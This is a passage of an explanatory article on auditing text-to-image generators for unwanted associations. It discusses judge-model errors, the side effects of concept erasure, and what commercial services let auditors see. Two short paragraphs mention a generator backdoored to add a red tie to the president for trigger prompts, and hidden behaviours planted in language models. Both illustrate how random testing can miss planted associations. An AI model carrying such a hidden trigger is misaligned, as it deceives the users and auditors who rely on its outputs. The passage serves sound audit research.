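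Another model then gave each token 1 point if it clearly described the hidden concept, half a point if it hinted at it and 0 if it was unrelated. The best method averaged 0.088, equivalent to less than one clearly relevant token in ten. It did best on pictures of old people, where it found words such as "grandfather", and scored only 0.038 on the president. Some tokens matched the pictures well according to CLIP but meant nothing to a person. Zheng and Fang recommend treating the results as candidate descriptions for people to check.

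This case was easy in some ways because the researchers had deliberately put the concept into the pictures by adding it to their Midjourney prompts. With the ants, an auditor might have one affected picture among hundreds, or none.

Newer systems do better on their own tests. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports detecting 91.6% of biases, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias, which was not designed for details such as spiky hair. But human annotators had chosen test pictures that contained only the intended biases. The result shows that a modern vision-language model can recognise a detail in such pictures, which is much easier than finding it among everything else a generator produces.

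### Mistakes by the judges

Nobody can check millions of pictures by eye, so nearly all of these audits use another model as the judge. The judge's mistakes quickly obscure rare effects. If it wrongly reports ants in 1% of ant-free pictures, it has only a 5% chance of passing 300 such pictures in a row. Missed ants are less damaging. If the judge misses 18% of them, the auditor needs about 365 clean pictures instead of 300.

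Judges can disagree considerably even when they are told what to look for. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen-Image draws known stereotypes when the prompt leaves the relevant attribute open. Qwen3-VL, one of the judges, labelled 52.5% of pictures as showing the stereotype, while GPT-5.4 labelled 37.0% that way. The two gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of pictures. Most of the difference arose because GPT-5.4 more often answered that a picture showed neither the stereotype nor its opposite. The bias is clearly real, since both judges found the opposite in about 5% of pictures or fewer, but its measured size depends on the judge. Both stereotype rates come from scenes that the researchers had selected because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype.

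Open-ended searches are harder for judges because nobody can tell them what to look for. The judges in Meng and colleagues' physics benchmark dropped to chance level when asked a general question about a video, and notes on the expected physics did not help. A judge that can confirm ants on a clock may therefore fail to report them when an auditor asks whether anything in the picture is unusual.

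Object detectors don't need questions, but they also miss things. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on the same set of about 3,000 pictures, and the resulting lists of concepts differed noticeably. Their method also doesn't cover artistic style, so it might detect the ants in a picture but not that the whole picture looks like a Dalí.

The judges also have unlisted associations. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes an automated search for these in vision-language models. The search uses captions and a language model to suggest what a model has wrongly linked. A judge that had learned to associate melting clocks with ants might mistake specks on the dial for insects. The judge and the generator may well have learned from some of the same web pictures, so a judge's agreement with the generator is weaker evidence than a person's.

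### Why removing one concept disturbs others

Once an auditor has found an unwanted association, the developer may try to remove it. Some methods do this by editing the weights so that the generator no longer responds to a concept. The simplest version takes the direction $d$ that represents the concept, scaled to length 1, and removes it from every other vector $v$:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot d)\,d$$

Removing one concept would leave the others unchanged if their directions were all at right angles. But Bradley found an average similarity of about 0.3 between unrelated phrases inside SDXL. At that similarity, removing one concept takes away 9% of the squared length of another's vector. Removing three such concepts that are at right angles to one another takes away 27%. This calculation only roughly describes how real methods work, but it shows why removing one concept can unintentionally damage others.

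*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the attributes of a removed object can move to other objects. For example, if a developer removes cars from a generator and a user requests a red car beside a bench, the bench may turn red. With a removal method called RECE, the generator drew the removed object with its attribute only about 24% of the time, but about 57% of the time it gave the attribute to an object that should have stayed the same. The second figure exceeded 50% for every method tested. Removing a concept can therefore create associations that did not exist at the original audit.

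The damage also depends on which concepts are removed together. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) removed ten different sets of three concepts from FLUX-dev and measured how well the model could still draw others. When parachutes, bananas and Siamese cats were removed, accuracy on the remaining concepts was 0.22 to 0.47 with three older methods and 0.78 with the new one. When springer spaniels, cassette players and chain saws were removed, accuracy was 0.76 to 0.87 with the older methods and 0.73 with the new one. A developer who tested only one of these sets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

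*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that its method removes concepts from FLUX with minimal interference. That may be true of the concepts the researchers checked, but establishing it for the rest would require the same enormous search as before, repeated after every edit.

Gentler corrections also depend on knowing what to correct. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes by rewriting prompts and adjusting the text vectors. A combined score for bias and agreement with the prompt improved by up to 9.5 points when the program received the exact stereotype for each prompt, but by at most 2.9 when it had to find the relevant stereotype in a database. Users can't always fix the problem themselves. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt specified a woman.

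### What outside auditors can see

Someone who audits a commercial generator usually sees only the prompt and the finished picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that the service typically has other components, such as filters on the prompt, a program that rewrites it and a check on the result. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT's image system rewrites prompts to improve quality and suppress unsafe content. If unrequested ants appear on the clock, the auditor can't tell whether the generator or the rewriter added them. The rewriter may also hide an association that would return if the company changed the rewriter.

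Refusals leave gaps in the evidence. When Dai and colleagues sent their neutral prompts to Nano Banana 2, it returned no picture for 21.2% of them, mostly those about race, religion and profession, which are the subjects where an auditor would most want results.

Open models are easier to study because auditors can choose the noise, bypass the rewriter and inspect the weights. But they often come without their training data, and collections as open as GPIC are unusual. The image developer Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14 out of 100, in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers.

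The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large text-to-image models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material, but doesn't require a list of individual pictures or captions. An auditor might learn from the summary that a company had collected pictures from an art site, but not how many of them showed ants on a melting clock.

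### Whether testing is enough

There is a good argument that testing the pictures is enough for most uses. A publisher of recipe illustrations can test a random sample of the prompts its staff write instead of examining 167 billion triples, because every combination will appear in the sample about as often as it does in practice. If none of 300 pictures from this sample contains ants, the publisher can be 95% confident that ants will appear in fewer than 1% of its illustrations, whatever the cause. Strong defaults, such as the wheelchairs, would show up in the first few pictures.

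This reasoning is weaker at a larger scale. If a service makes 4 billion pictures a week, an association that appears in one picture in a million will appear in 4,000 of them, and ruling out that rate takes about 3 million samples without the association. The reasoning also fails if someone has planted an association on purpose. Zheng and Fang describe earlier work in which researchers trained a generator to add a red tie to the president for certain ordinary prompts, while unrelated prompts produced normal pictures. Random testing would find the tie only if the sample happened to include one of the prompts that trigger it.

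Such cases support the argument that auditors need internal access, because a link may be visible in the weights even if no test has triggered it. *RAIGen* (2026) looks for attributes that a generator represents internally but rarely draws, which testing would tend to miss. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in language models. But an auditor with full access to an image generator could still miss links, because the generator has an enormous number of internal features, few of which anyone has labelled.

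Companies could also give auditors more than finished pictures without releasing the weights. An auditor who could see the rewritten prompt and repeat a picture with the same noise could much more easily separate the rewriter's contribution from the generator's. With a search tool for the training captions, an auditor who suspected Dalí's influence could look for captions that mention both ants and clocks and check the accompanying pictures.
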